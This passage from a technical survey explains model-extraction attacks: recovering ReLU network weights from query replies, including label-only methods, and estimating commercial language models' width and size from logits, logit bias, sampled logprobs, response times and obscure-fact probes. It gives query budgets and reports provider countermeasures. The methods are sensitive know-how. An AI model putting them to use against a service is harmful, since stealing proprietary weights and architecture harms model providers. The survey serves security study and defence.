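| Total, or unrounded probability | 11 | Exact |
| Label | About 200 | 20 bits |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 | Exact |
| Counterfactual, sum of changes | 11 | Exact |
| Robust counterfactual, straight-line distance | 2 | Exact |
| Robust counterfactual, sum of changes | 22 | Exact |

The counterfactual rows apply when the attacker can enter any real numbers and the service returns the true nearest point. A lender that suggests only realistic changes in round amounts would reveal less per reply. The case is still practical because, as Otto and colleagues point out, banking rules often favour linear models because they are interpretable.

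### Reading weights from changes of slope

A ReLU network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a total as a linear classifier does, and replaces it with zero if it is negative. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is linear, so its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where some neuron's total is exactly zero. An input on a crease is called a critical point. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* begins by collecting many critical points.

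The attacker draws a random line through the input space and measures the output's slope near both ends. If the slopes differ, at least one neuron switches on or off in between, so the attacker halves the line and repeats. Finding the switch by halving alone would take one step for every bit of precision. The 2020 attack needs fewer steps when only one neuron switches between two points, because the output there consists of two straight pieces and the attacker can calculate where they meet from the value and slope at each end. The attacker then queries the predicted meeting point and continues halving if the output doesn't match the prediction.

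At a critical point, the attacker queries the model a small step in each direction along one input, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the point itself. The linear terms cancel, leaving a value proportional to the size of the switching neuron's weight on that input.

Suppose that near the point (1, 1) a network with two inputs computes 3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + 5x₁, where 5x₁ stands for all the neurons that do not switch on or off nearby. The output at (1, 1) is 5. Moving 0.01 forward and back along x₁ gives outputs of 5.11 and 4.95, and their sum exceeds twice 5 by 0.06. The same steps along x₂ give 5 and 5.03, an excess of 0.03, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. Stepping along both inputs together gives an excess of 0.03. It would have been 0.09 if the weights had the same sign, so the signs are opposite. The weights are therefore 2 and −1 up to scale,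 and since the neuron's input to the ReLU is zero at (1, 1), the bias is −1 on the same scale.

These measurements take about 4d queries per critical point, where d is the number of inputs to the network. That is about 3,100 queries per critical point for a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit.

The neuron's overall sign is still ambiguous. Weights of −2 and 1 with a bias of 1 would produce a crease in the same place, but the neuron would be on where it was previously off. The attacker cannot tell the two apart from the measurements, because max(0, z) and max(0, −z) differ only by z, a linear term that other neurons could supply. If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can usually find one change to the input that raises only this neuron's total and another that lowers only this total. The output stays the same for the change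 that leaves the neuron off, so a few queries are enough to determine the sign.

In wider layers, such inputs generally do not exist, so the 2020 attack tests every combination of signs against critical points it has already collected. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the computation doubles with each added neuron. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has 2^256, which is far too many to try.

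### Removing a layer and starting again

Once a layer is known, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat the next layer as the new first layer. The last layer is linear, so the attacker solves for it the same way as for a linear classifier that returns scores. Recovering deeper layers is more complicated than recovering the first, for several reasons.

The attacker cannot tell from a single critical point which layer its neuron belongs to, so they apply the same procedure to every critical point and compare the results. Two points from the same neuron in the current layer give the same weights up to scale, while points from deeper neurons give results that look unrelated. To find at least two points for each of N neurons, the attacker needs well over N ln N points, or more than 3,000 for 500 neurons, because random lines hit some neurons many times before they hit others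 once.

In deeper layers, each critical point also reveals only some of a neuron's weights. On average, half the neurons in the previous layer output zero at any given input, and the attacker cannot measure the weights applied to those outputs. The attacker has to merge partial sets of weights from several critical points, matching them where they overlap.

Errors also grow with depth. The 2020 attack first recovers weights to about one part in a million, but by the second layer the error has grown to one part in ten thousand, which can make the third layer impossible to recover. To prevent this, the attacker uses the rough weights to predict where a neuron should switch, searches nearby for the points where it actually does, and solves for the weights again. This reduces the relative error from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better.

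| Step | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Finding critical points | Queries |
| Measuring changes of slope | Queries |
| Matching points to neurons | Computation |
| Settling signs, narrow layers | A few queries per neuron |
| Settling signs, wide layers | Computation |
| Refining the weights | Queries |
| Solving for the last layer | Few queries, little computation |

### Budgets with exact outputs

The 2020 tests covered networks with up to 100,480 weights. In the table below, 784-128-1 means 784 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output.

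| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 1.5 × 10^−11 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 7 × 10^−12 |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10^−9 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1 × 10^−12 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10^−10 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10^−9 |

(The paper lists 420 weights for 10-20-20-1, but the layer sizes give 620.)

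The smallest network took more than 300 queries per weight and the largest about 30. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of inputs, since one critical point reveals 784 weights in the largest network and only ten in the smallest. For the largest network, the attacker recovered 100,480 weights to about 29 bits each with 3 million queries, or roughly one bit per query. This is far less than the 64 bits a reply could carry, because the attacker uses most replies only to measure small differences from other replies.

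Earlier attacks needed more queries or were much less precise. A method by Jagielski and colleagues used 1.2 million queries on the 784-128-1 network, fewer than half as many as the later attack, but left an error of 0.29 in some weights. A method by Rolnick and Körding used 34 million queries on the 10-20-20-1 network and failed in all ten attempts.

After 2020, the main obstacle was the exponential-time search for the neurons' signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced it with a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons. The test network classified small colour photographs and had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters.

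### Working from labels alone

None of this works if the interface returns only a label. A neuron can switch on or off without changing the label, so the attacker cannot detect most critical points or measure the slopes around them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* lists label-only replies among the defences that would easily defeat its attack.

In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a way around this for very small networks with a single output. They estimate that their attack needs on the order of d·2^n·log₂(1/ε) queries and n·2^(n² + n + k) steps of computation, where d is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons, k the number of hidden layers and ε the tolerance. Leaving out constants, a network with 1,024 inputs and four neurons in two layers would take about 330,000 queries at 20 bits of precision,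 and 17 million steps. With ten neurons, it would take 21 million queries and about 5 × 10³⁴ steps. The paper reports extracting networks with up to 100,000 parameters in a few hours, but the networks it tested had at most four hidden neurons in total, so nearly all the parameters were weights on the inputs.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) made it possible to extract larger networks by studying the shape of the boundary between two labels. The boundary is flat except at critical points, where a neuron switches and the boundary bends. An attacker can therefore find a critical point without seeing any scores by following the boundary until its direction changes.

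With three inputs, the boundary is a surface like folded paper, and each fold is a straight line lying in the plane where some first-layer neuron's total is zero. Many planes contain that line, so the attacker needs a second fold made by the same neuron to determine the right one. Two unrelated lines in space almost never share a plane, so the attacker can also test whether two folds belong to the same neuron by checking whether they lie in a common plane. The same reasoning works with more inputs and, once the earlier layers are known, for deeper neurons.

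To measure a fold, the attacker has to find the direction of the flat piece on each side of it. This requires about d boundary points per piece, where d is the number of inputs, and the attacker locates each point by binary search. With 3,072 inputs and 40 search steps per point, measuring a single fold takes around 250,000 queries.

Carlini and colleagues report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a photograph classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using a standard server with a graphics processor. They estimate that the earlier label-only attack would take time 2^256 on the same network. However, their demonstration used more than labels. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the experimental code used the network's internal gradients or the identities of its neurons to find folds, group them and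 compute weights. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) makes the same point about the tests of sign recovery on trained networks. Carlini and colleagues' result is good evidence that the boundary's shape determines the weights, but it does not measure how many queries an outsider would need.

### Is the cost polynomial?

An attack is polynomial in queries or computation if the amount it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Carlini and colleagues claim this for both. They also say the 2024 attack on very small networks uses a polynomial number of queries, although that attack's own analysis gives a factor of 2^n.

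In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the claim that the number of queries is polynomial. That claim assumes that an attacker can find folds for any neuron with a reasonable number of queries, which holds if neurons switch on and off fairly often. In their tests on accurate trained networks, some neurons kept the same state through a large number of queries, and the number needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. If a neuron is off at only one input in a billion, an attacker sampling inputs at random has to try about a billion to see it switch once.

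Neurons that are always off never affect the output, so an attacker can ignore them. A neuron that is always on passes its weighted sum to the next layer for every input, so an attacker who leaves it out gets the following layers wrong. Ito and colleagues find that a single such neuron can make the attack fail. If the neuron never switches, no number of queries will find its fold.

Others had noticed these neurons but treated them as less important. According to Ito and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues remark that they are rare, and the team behind the 2023 attack found none in its network. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if a neuron has no effect on the shape of the boundary, but consider this unlikely in a normally trained network. Ito and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they found the problem in normally trained networks. Their evidence suggests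 that the problem matters even if these neurons are rare, since one is enough to cause it.

Ito and colleagues also propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction. An always-on neuron is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs h, so it outputs w·h + b and contributes c(w·h + b) to a neuron in the next layer that gives it weight c. The attacker can therefore treat the next layer as if it had direct connections to h. Neurons in the next layer switch more often, so their folds are easier to find. The weights the attacker recovers for them include the term c·w. With only one always-on neuron, these extra terms are all multiples of the same w.

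The resulting model matches the original's outputs as long as the neurons treated as always on or always off stay that way. Ito and colleagues argue that the chance of an input breaking this condition is exponentially small. For typical trained networks, polynomially many queries therefore seem enough to produce a copy that is right on nearly every input, but they cannot guarantee one that is right on every input. Jagielski and colleagues had already ruled out a polynomial method that works on every network by proving that some networks require exponentially many queries, even when the attacker sees full scores.

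A polynomial-time method can also be too slow in practice. To group folds by neuron, Carlini and colleagues compare every pair, and each comparison takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. They left this step out of their reported running time and estimated that it would take weeks for a million folds. Chen, Tang and colleagues timed the method and found it much slower. Grouping only 2,000 folds would take 847 hours. For 100,000 folds from the 935,370-parameter network, they estimate that the first layer would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years.

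### Query counts from August 2026

Chen and colleagues sped up the grouping by calculating an approximate set of weights from each fold separately. Two folds belong to the same neuron if their approximate weights point in nearly the same or opposite directions, which takes one quick multiplication to check. Grouping the 2,000 folds this way took about a minute.

They then used only the output labels of a network trained on handwritten digits to recover its weights up to sign. The network had 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. They also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier designed in the 1990s.

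| Target | Queries | Hours | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, all 64 neurons | 21 million | 0.05 | 5 × 10^−14 |
| Layer 2, all 64 neurons | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | 4 × 10^−13 |
| Layer 3, 26 of 64 neurons | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | 12.7 | 1.3 × 10^−11 |

Layer 1 took about 5,000 queries per weight and layer 2 about 440,000, compared with the 30 to 300 per weight that the 2020 attack needed with exact outputs. Layer 2 required about 300,000 folds at some 6,000 queries each, roughly the number needed to measure two flat pieces in 64 dimensions. The running times are short only because the team ran the network on its own computers. Through an interface capped at 10,000 requests a minute, the 1.8 billion queries for layer 2 would take about four months.

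A convolutional layer slides the same small grid of weights, or kernel, across an image, so many neurons share the same weights. Chen and colleagues therefore group folds from different neurons, since they all reveal the same kernel. Recovering the 2,550 kernel weights in LeNet-5's two convolutional layers still took more than 800,000 queries per weight. An earlier attack that used exact outputs on the same kind of network needed about a thirteenth as many queries in total, 164 million.

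Chen and colleagues also applied their method to the first two layers of the 935,370-parameter network. They report 7.2 million queries, fewer than the totals for the smaller network, but they used internal gradients to help find the folds in this test. The queries average only about 70 for each of the 100,000 folds, far too few to measure even one flat piece in 3,072 dimensions. They recovered 238 of the 256 neurons in the second layer.

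### Signs without extra queries

Carlini and colleagues determine a neuron's sign by starting at one of its folds and walking along the decision boundary in two opposite directions. The walk in the direction that turns the neuron on tends to reach a deeper-layer neuron's fold sooner. This tendency is weak, so they combine results from 100 to 1,000 starting points. In a true label-only attack, each walk would also require many queries to detect new folds and measure the boundary's direction beyond them.

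Ito and colleagues reuse measurements the attacker already has to find the side of a fold where a neuron is on. The neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the boundary only on that side, sometimes strongly and sometimes weakly, so the angle between the weights and the boundary should vary more from fold to fold there than on the other side. In deeper layers, distortion from earlier layers hides this difference, so the method adds a correction based on the other neurons in the same layer.

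About 50 folds per neuron are enough, and the attacker has often already collected that many. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in layers 2 to 5, excluding neurons that never switch. Another September paper, *Normal Alignment* (2026), also determines signs from the directions of the boundary on either side of a fold, and claims exact recovery of all signs in polynomial time. Its votes are most often wrong when confidence is lowest, so the attacker can concentrate on checking those neurons.

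Ito and colleagues used the new sign method to carry out what they describe as the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete demonstration to an updated version of their paper, but on an artificial network with untrained weights. The networks that Ito and colleagues extracted had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained to recognise digits or items of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. This figure does not measure agreement on the kinds of images the networks were trained to classify.

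### Unknown architectures

Almost all of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the width of each. Two papers from September 2026 remove this assumption.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use exact outputs to attack fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They guess that a layer has one neuron, run part of the attack, and raise the guess by one until the results fit. If the guess is too high by three, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros, because they include connections from three neurons that do not exist. They identify the last hidden layer separately so that they can tell when to stop. The complete attack worked on a range of networks, including some with layers wider than the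 input.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks, with either exact outputs or labels. A convolutional neuron has non-zero weights only for the patch of the image it covers. The positions of these weights therefore reveal the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step, while repeated values reveal how many kernels the layer has. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested with only a few additional queries, so keeping the architecture secret seems to do little to hinder an attack that already works.

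### Distance from deployed models

The largest network in these experiments has about 1.2 million parameters, and the attack on it used exact outputs. According to Ito and colleagues, complete extraction from trained models was not demonstrated until 2026, even with exact outputs. With labels alone, the trained networks that have been completely extracted have 64 to 96 hidden neurons. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, about 20 times as many as the largest network here. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 150,000 times as many.

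*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that these attacks typically depend on 64-bit arithmetic as well as small or simple networks, and rules them out for its own larger convolutional models, which use 16-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit number has about 11 significant binary digits at most, so rounding causes errors of around one part in 2,000. The 2020 attack could fail at the third layer even when its second-layer weights were accurate to one part in 10,000. Real interfaces also restrict inputs. If an image service accepts only whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255, the attacker can halve a pixel's range no more than eight times.

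Deep networks remain difficult to extract even when the attacker can see inside them. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack with access to gradients, the outputs of hidden neurons and the target's own parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of the largest artificial network, the attack recovered none of the neurons when the network used ReLU, but 51 to 57 when it used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with zero and so never completely hides a neuron's value. On two photograph classifiers, the reconstructed models agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. These results come from one implementation, and a better one might recover more.

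This kind of attack is harder to apply to language models. Their inputs are tokens, so an attacker cannot move continuously from one input to another, and many use smooth activation functions that produce no creases. An attacker who only needs similar behaviour can instead train a copy on the model's outputs. However, the final step from a language model's last hidden layer to its logits is linear, so the equation solving that works on linear classifiers is useful there.

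## Recovering the width and size of commercial language models

For each prompt, a language model's earlier layers produce a list of h numbers called the hidden state, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The linear last layer multiplies the hidden state by a weight matrix to give one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The width is typically a few thousand, while a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and this difference lets an outsider measure h from the logits. Width tends to rise with the total number of parameters, which most developers of commercial models keep secret.

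### Why stacked replies stop adding information

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and its last layer turns a hidden state (a, b) into the logits a, b and a + b. One prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1). A third gives (3, 2, 5), which is three times the first plus twice the second. Every later output will also be a combination of the first two, so an observer who sees only logits can conclude that the width is 2.

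Let W be the last layer's weights, with one row per token and h columns, and let the columns of H be the hidden states for n prompts. The logits for all the prompts form the matrix Q = WH. Its rank, the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others, can't exceed h because W has only h columns. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues use this limit to estimate the width h. The attacker sends random prompts and adds the logits for each to Q as a new column, until new columns stop raising the rank.

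Logits for slightly more than h tokens, where h is the model's width, normally have the same rank as logits for the whole vocabulary. The attacker therefore needs logits for only about h tokens on each of about h prompts, or about h² logits in total.

### The convergence curve

Models round their arithmetic, so no reply is an exact linear combination of earlier ones, and the exact rank of Q keeps rising with every prompt. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of Q, which measure how strongly the stacked replies vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The hidden state produces large singular values, while rounding produces tiny ones. The attacker sorts the values from largest to smallest, finds the largest ratio between neighbours, and counts the values before that drop.

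Pythia-1.4B, an open model, has a width of 2,048. With 1,000 prompts, Q has 1,000 large singular values and no drop, so the attacker learns only that the width is at least 1,000. With 2,000 prompts, they learn only that it is at least 2,000. The drop appears just past 2,048 prompts, and further prompts add only tiny values. The attacker can recognise this point without knowing the width, because the number of large values stops rising. An average grows steadily more precise with each reply, but this method gives no upper bound on the width until the number of prompts passes it, and then a few more prompts are enough to determine it.

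Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192, and in five of them the count was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but gave a count of 757, because its hidden states effectively use only 757 dimensions. All six widths are multiples of 64, so an attacker who rounded each count to the nearest multiple of 64 would have recovered all six.

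### From logprobs to logits

No commercial interface known to Carlini and colleagues returned full logits. But at the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens and accepted a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit to make that token more or less likely. A request could bias up to 300 tokens by between −100 and 100.

To measure an unlikely token's logit, the attacker adds a bias large enough to lift the token into the top five, then compares its logprob with that of the originally most likely token, the reference. For example, with a bias of 20, the biased token might have a logprob of −0.3 and the reference −12. Subtracting the bias from their difference of 11.7 leaves −8.3, so the token's real logit is 8.3 below the reference's. The term that turns logits into logprobs is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. Each query can return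 four biased tokens alongside the reference, which gives four logits.

These logits are all relative to the reference token's logit, but the rank argument still holds because subtracting that token's row from every row of W leaves a matrix with only h columns.

A provider could return only the top token's logprob and allow no bias except −1. The attacker then lowers one unlikely token's logit by 1 and measures the small rise in the top token's logprob. If the lowered token had a probability of 0.01, the rise is about 0.006. If it had a probability of one in a million, the rise is less than a millionth, so rounding in the reply removes much of the information.

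Even without logprobs, the attacker can find the bias at which a token becomes the model's first choice, using the same binary search that locates a hidden threshold. Testing many tokens in one query greatly reduces the number of queries needed.

| What the interface returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Four tokens against a reference | 23.0 | 0.25 |
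| Top five logprobs | Five tokens, solving equations | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top logprob, bias of 0 or −1 | Change in the top token | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only | Halving, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Halving, many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Chosen token only | Improved search over many tokens | 18.0 | 3.7 |

In practice, the method that reads five logits per query does not outperform the one that reads four, even though it reads more per query. Its equations magnify small errors, so the attacker has to repeat queries and still ends up with half the precision.

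None of these methods can find the logits' common level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding reveals it. In the standard 32-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are 2^−20 apart, but numbers between 16 and 32 are twice as far apart. A small bias added to a logit can therefore change it at one level but be rounded away at another, which changes the token that the model chooses. An attacker who knows roughly where the logits lie can recover two of them exactly with at most 52 queries. The common level makes no difference to the width. Chen and Gong also recovered the whole last layer of a small model using only the tokens that the model chose, up to the same kind of ambiguity that limits the 2024 attack.

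### Five OpenAI models in 2024

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the four-logit attack on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish two of them.

| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost | Queries for the whole layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
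| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | under 4 million (estimate) | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 |

At four logits per query, finding a width of h takes about h²/4 queries, and recovering the whole layer takes about h times the vocabulary size, divided by four. For ada, the width should take about 262,000 queries, and the layer about 12.8 million if the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's. The published limits are 2 million queries for the width, which is well above this estimate, and 20 million for the layer, which is fairly close.

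The published figure of 4 million queries in the babbage-002 row fails this check. Extracting the model's whole layer would take at least 19 million queries with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the figure is probably a misprint for 40 million.

Under these formulas, doubling the width quadruples the number of queries needed to find it but only doubles the number needed to recover the layer, as long as the vocabulary stays the same.

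The recovered layer is W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, which mixes the numbers in the hidden state without changing any logit. For ada, this matrix has about a million entries and the layer has about 51 million, so the ambiguity covers only 2% of the numbers. After the recovered layer was aligned with W as closely as possible, the typical error in ada's weights was 0.0005, compared with about 0.02 for randomly initialised weights on the open models.

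### What the providers changed

Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack before publishing it, and both companies changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already closed a related vulnerability in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that echoed the prompt, which had given them logprobs for every position in a prompt at once.

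A provider can remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. It can also refuse requests that use both logit bias and logprobs, but according to Carlini and colleagues, this only makes the attack about ten times more expensive. A more deceptive defence widens W with extra columns of small weights and feeds them random noise. Carlini and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. An attacker would see a convincing drop in the singular values, but at the wrong width.

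Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same leak and reported it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They saw little reason to close it, because they judged that benefits such as letting customers detect unannounced changes to a model outweigh the harm to providers.

It is unclear how far the restrictions go today. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal one logprob per generated token and no longer accept logit bias. But *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes OpenAI's interface as still offering logit bias together with the top token's logprob, more than a year after the 2024 attack. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via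 Logit Bias* (2026) reports that several hosted services include logit bias in their documentation. Where a service still accepts logit bias, some version of the cheaper attack probably still works.

### Finding the width from one logprob at a time

Ellis and colleagues designed an attack called NightVision for services that have removed logit bias. Each query returns one token sampled from the model's output distribution, along with that token's logprob. The attacker can't request the logprob of a particular token and has to wait until the model produces it. Different prompts produce different tokens, so the matrix built from the replies has many missing entries, and computing singular values requires a complete matrix.

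NightVision fills the gaps by repeating each prompt until several thousand tokens have appeared under all of them, which Ellis and colleagues call common-set prompting. Ordinary sentences would not work as prompts, because nearly all the probability would fall on one next word. They instead use strings of five random characters from sources such as Arabic, Braille and emoji, and improve them by changing one character at a time and keeping changes that lower the probability of the most likely token. They also set the temperature, which controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, to 2, the maximum on most interfaces. For one good prompt, this cut the top 100 tokens' share of the probability from 68% to 14%. The attacker then discards the prompts and tokens with the most gaps until the remaining matrix is complete.

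A theorem in the paper gives a sufficient number of samples per prompt, under the simplifying assumption that every token is equally likely. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the attacker samples a prompt N times, a given token is missing with probability of about e^(−N/V). It appears under all D prompts with probability (1 − e^(−N/V))^D. Multiplying this probability by V gives the expected number of tokens that appear under every prompt. The attacker chooses N so that this number exceeds the model's width, with a margin for random variation.

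For a vocabulary of 100,000, a width of 4,096, the same number of prompts and a 95% chance of success, the theorem gives about 717,000 samples per prompt, or a total of 2.9 billion queries. Doubling the width and the number of prompts adds 13% to the samples per prompt, so the total rises by a factor of about 2.3. Real probabilities are uneven, and a token that is ten times rarer than average takes ten times as many samples to appear. Discarding the worst prompts reduces the number of samples needed. In a test on a model with 135 million parameters, common-set prompting needed fewer samples than the version of the bound for uneven probabilities.

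Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. They used 20,000 prompts and up to a million samples of each. NightVision estimated the width of twelve models to within 10%, and four of those estimates were exact. The average error was 23% overall and 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. On the hardest models the error was between 49% and 64%.

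### What the width costs without logit bias

The median attack used about 4 × 10^11 tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens, compared with at most $800 for the width of either GPT-3.5 model in 2024. At about 40 tokens per query, the attack needed around 10 billion queries, which would take nearly two years at 10,000 a minute. Most of the tokens come from a system prompt that the service adds to every request, so caching or a discount for repeated text would lower the cost.

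Ellis and colleagues report that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier attack. This range covers only the cases in which NightVision came within 30% of the true width, whereas the earlier attack is normally exact or off by one. The comparison also assumes that the earlier attack measures the logits of the whole vocabulary, one per query, which takes about 13.5 billion tokens for a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. An attacker who wants only the width can measure the logits of about 4,100 tokens per prompt instead, which reduces the total to roughly 550 million tokens, or $550 at the same price. Compared with this smaller attack, a reported ratio of 33 becomes about 800. Removing logit bias therefore seems to have been a stronger defence than the published range suggests, although a better way of choosing prompts could reduce the difference.

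Sampling can also stop too early to reveal the width. A matrix with 2,000 columns has at most 2,000 singular values, whatever the model's width, so a common set of 2,000 tokens can show only that the width is at least about 2,000. Ellis and colleagues call such a spectrum unsaturated. Even at the maximum budget, the range NightVision searched was still well below Llama-3.1-8B's true width of 4,096.

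Even with enough tokens, NightVision's curve is harder to interpret than the one from 2024 because its singular values shrink gradually instead of dropping abruptly. Ellis and colleagues therefore look for the curve's sharpest bend. For OLMo-3 7B, their method first narrowed the width to between 3,585 and 4,730, then found the bend very close to the true width of 4,096. An attacker can check whether the estimate has saturated by adding samples. If it keeps rising, the current figure is only a lower bound.

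### Depth and size from response times

NightVision also estimates the number of layers from how long the model takes to answer. When the prompt is very long and the reply is only a few tokens, the model spends most of that time comparing the prompt's tokens with one another in every layer. This work is proportional to L × ℓ² × d, where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt's length and d the width. The attacker measures the response times of open models with known dimensions to find the constant of proportionality, then measures the target's response times at several prompt lengths and solves for L.

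A formula for a typical design gives the parameter count. In a model with width d, vocabulary size V and the proportions of Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 13d² parameters, and converting tokens to and from hidden states adds 2Vd. For 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the total is 8.0 billion, which matches the size of Llama 3 8B.

An error in the width carries over to the layers' parameter count, but an opposite error in L partly cancels it. If the estimate of d is 30% too low, L comes out 43% too high, and the parameter count is 30% too low.

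This step needs only about 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price, but a larger budget hardly improves the estimates. Even with the true width supplied, the average error for both depth and parameter count was around 50% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and often over 100% for smaller ones. The errors come mainly from the formula rather than from noisy timings. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, follow a different line from the others, and repeating the measurements would not correct for that. A commercial service adds unknowns, such as its hardware and how many customers share it, and Ellis and colleagues have not tested the method under such varied conditions.

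### Size from obscure facts

An auditor can also estimate a model's size from its written answers alone, by testing how many obscure facts it has stored. Research on open models suggests that they store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model can't work out the founding year of a little-known museum from other facts, so it has to store the year, which takes about nine bits if there are about 500 plausible years. A model that answers many such questions correctly must therefore have many parameters.

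Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, assembled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and removed 89 that were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer. Many ask for founding years, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li then tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, so a closed model's score gives an estimate of its size.

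To test the conversion, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. For a new model, the 90% interval runs from about a third to three times the estimate. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Asking more questions would not narrow this interval much. A factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to eight points of accuracy, while the random error from about 1,300 questions is at most about 1.4 points. Most of the spread must come from differences between models of the same size, such as their training data and how readily they guess.

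Refusals are the clearest source of bias. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower. On Li's scale, the score gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size, but it is far more likely to reflect a change in behaviour than in parameter count. Li therefore treats size estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

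Estimates above a trillion parameters have little support because only a couple of open models are that large. Li also used six models to sort the questions by difficulty. This inflates those models' own scores, so Li left the Gemini 3 family out of the estimates.

The size estimates also depend on the scoring rule. An earlier version of the paper subtracted points for wrong answers and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the largest estimates depended heavily on this penalty and that the code did not match the described scoring. Li removed the penalty, and the estimate fell by half. In the discussion of their critique, one reader suggested that developers may stop training models on very obscure facts, which would make future models look smaller than they are. Another asked whether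 a small model trained on a larger one's outputs might look larger than it is.

### Size from famous texts

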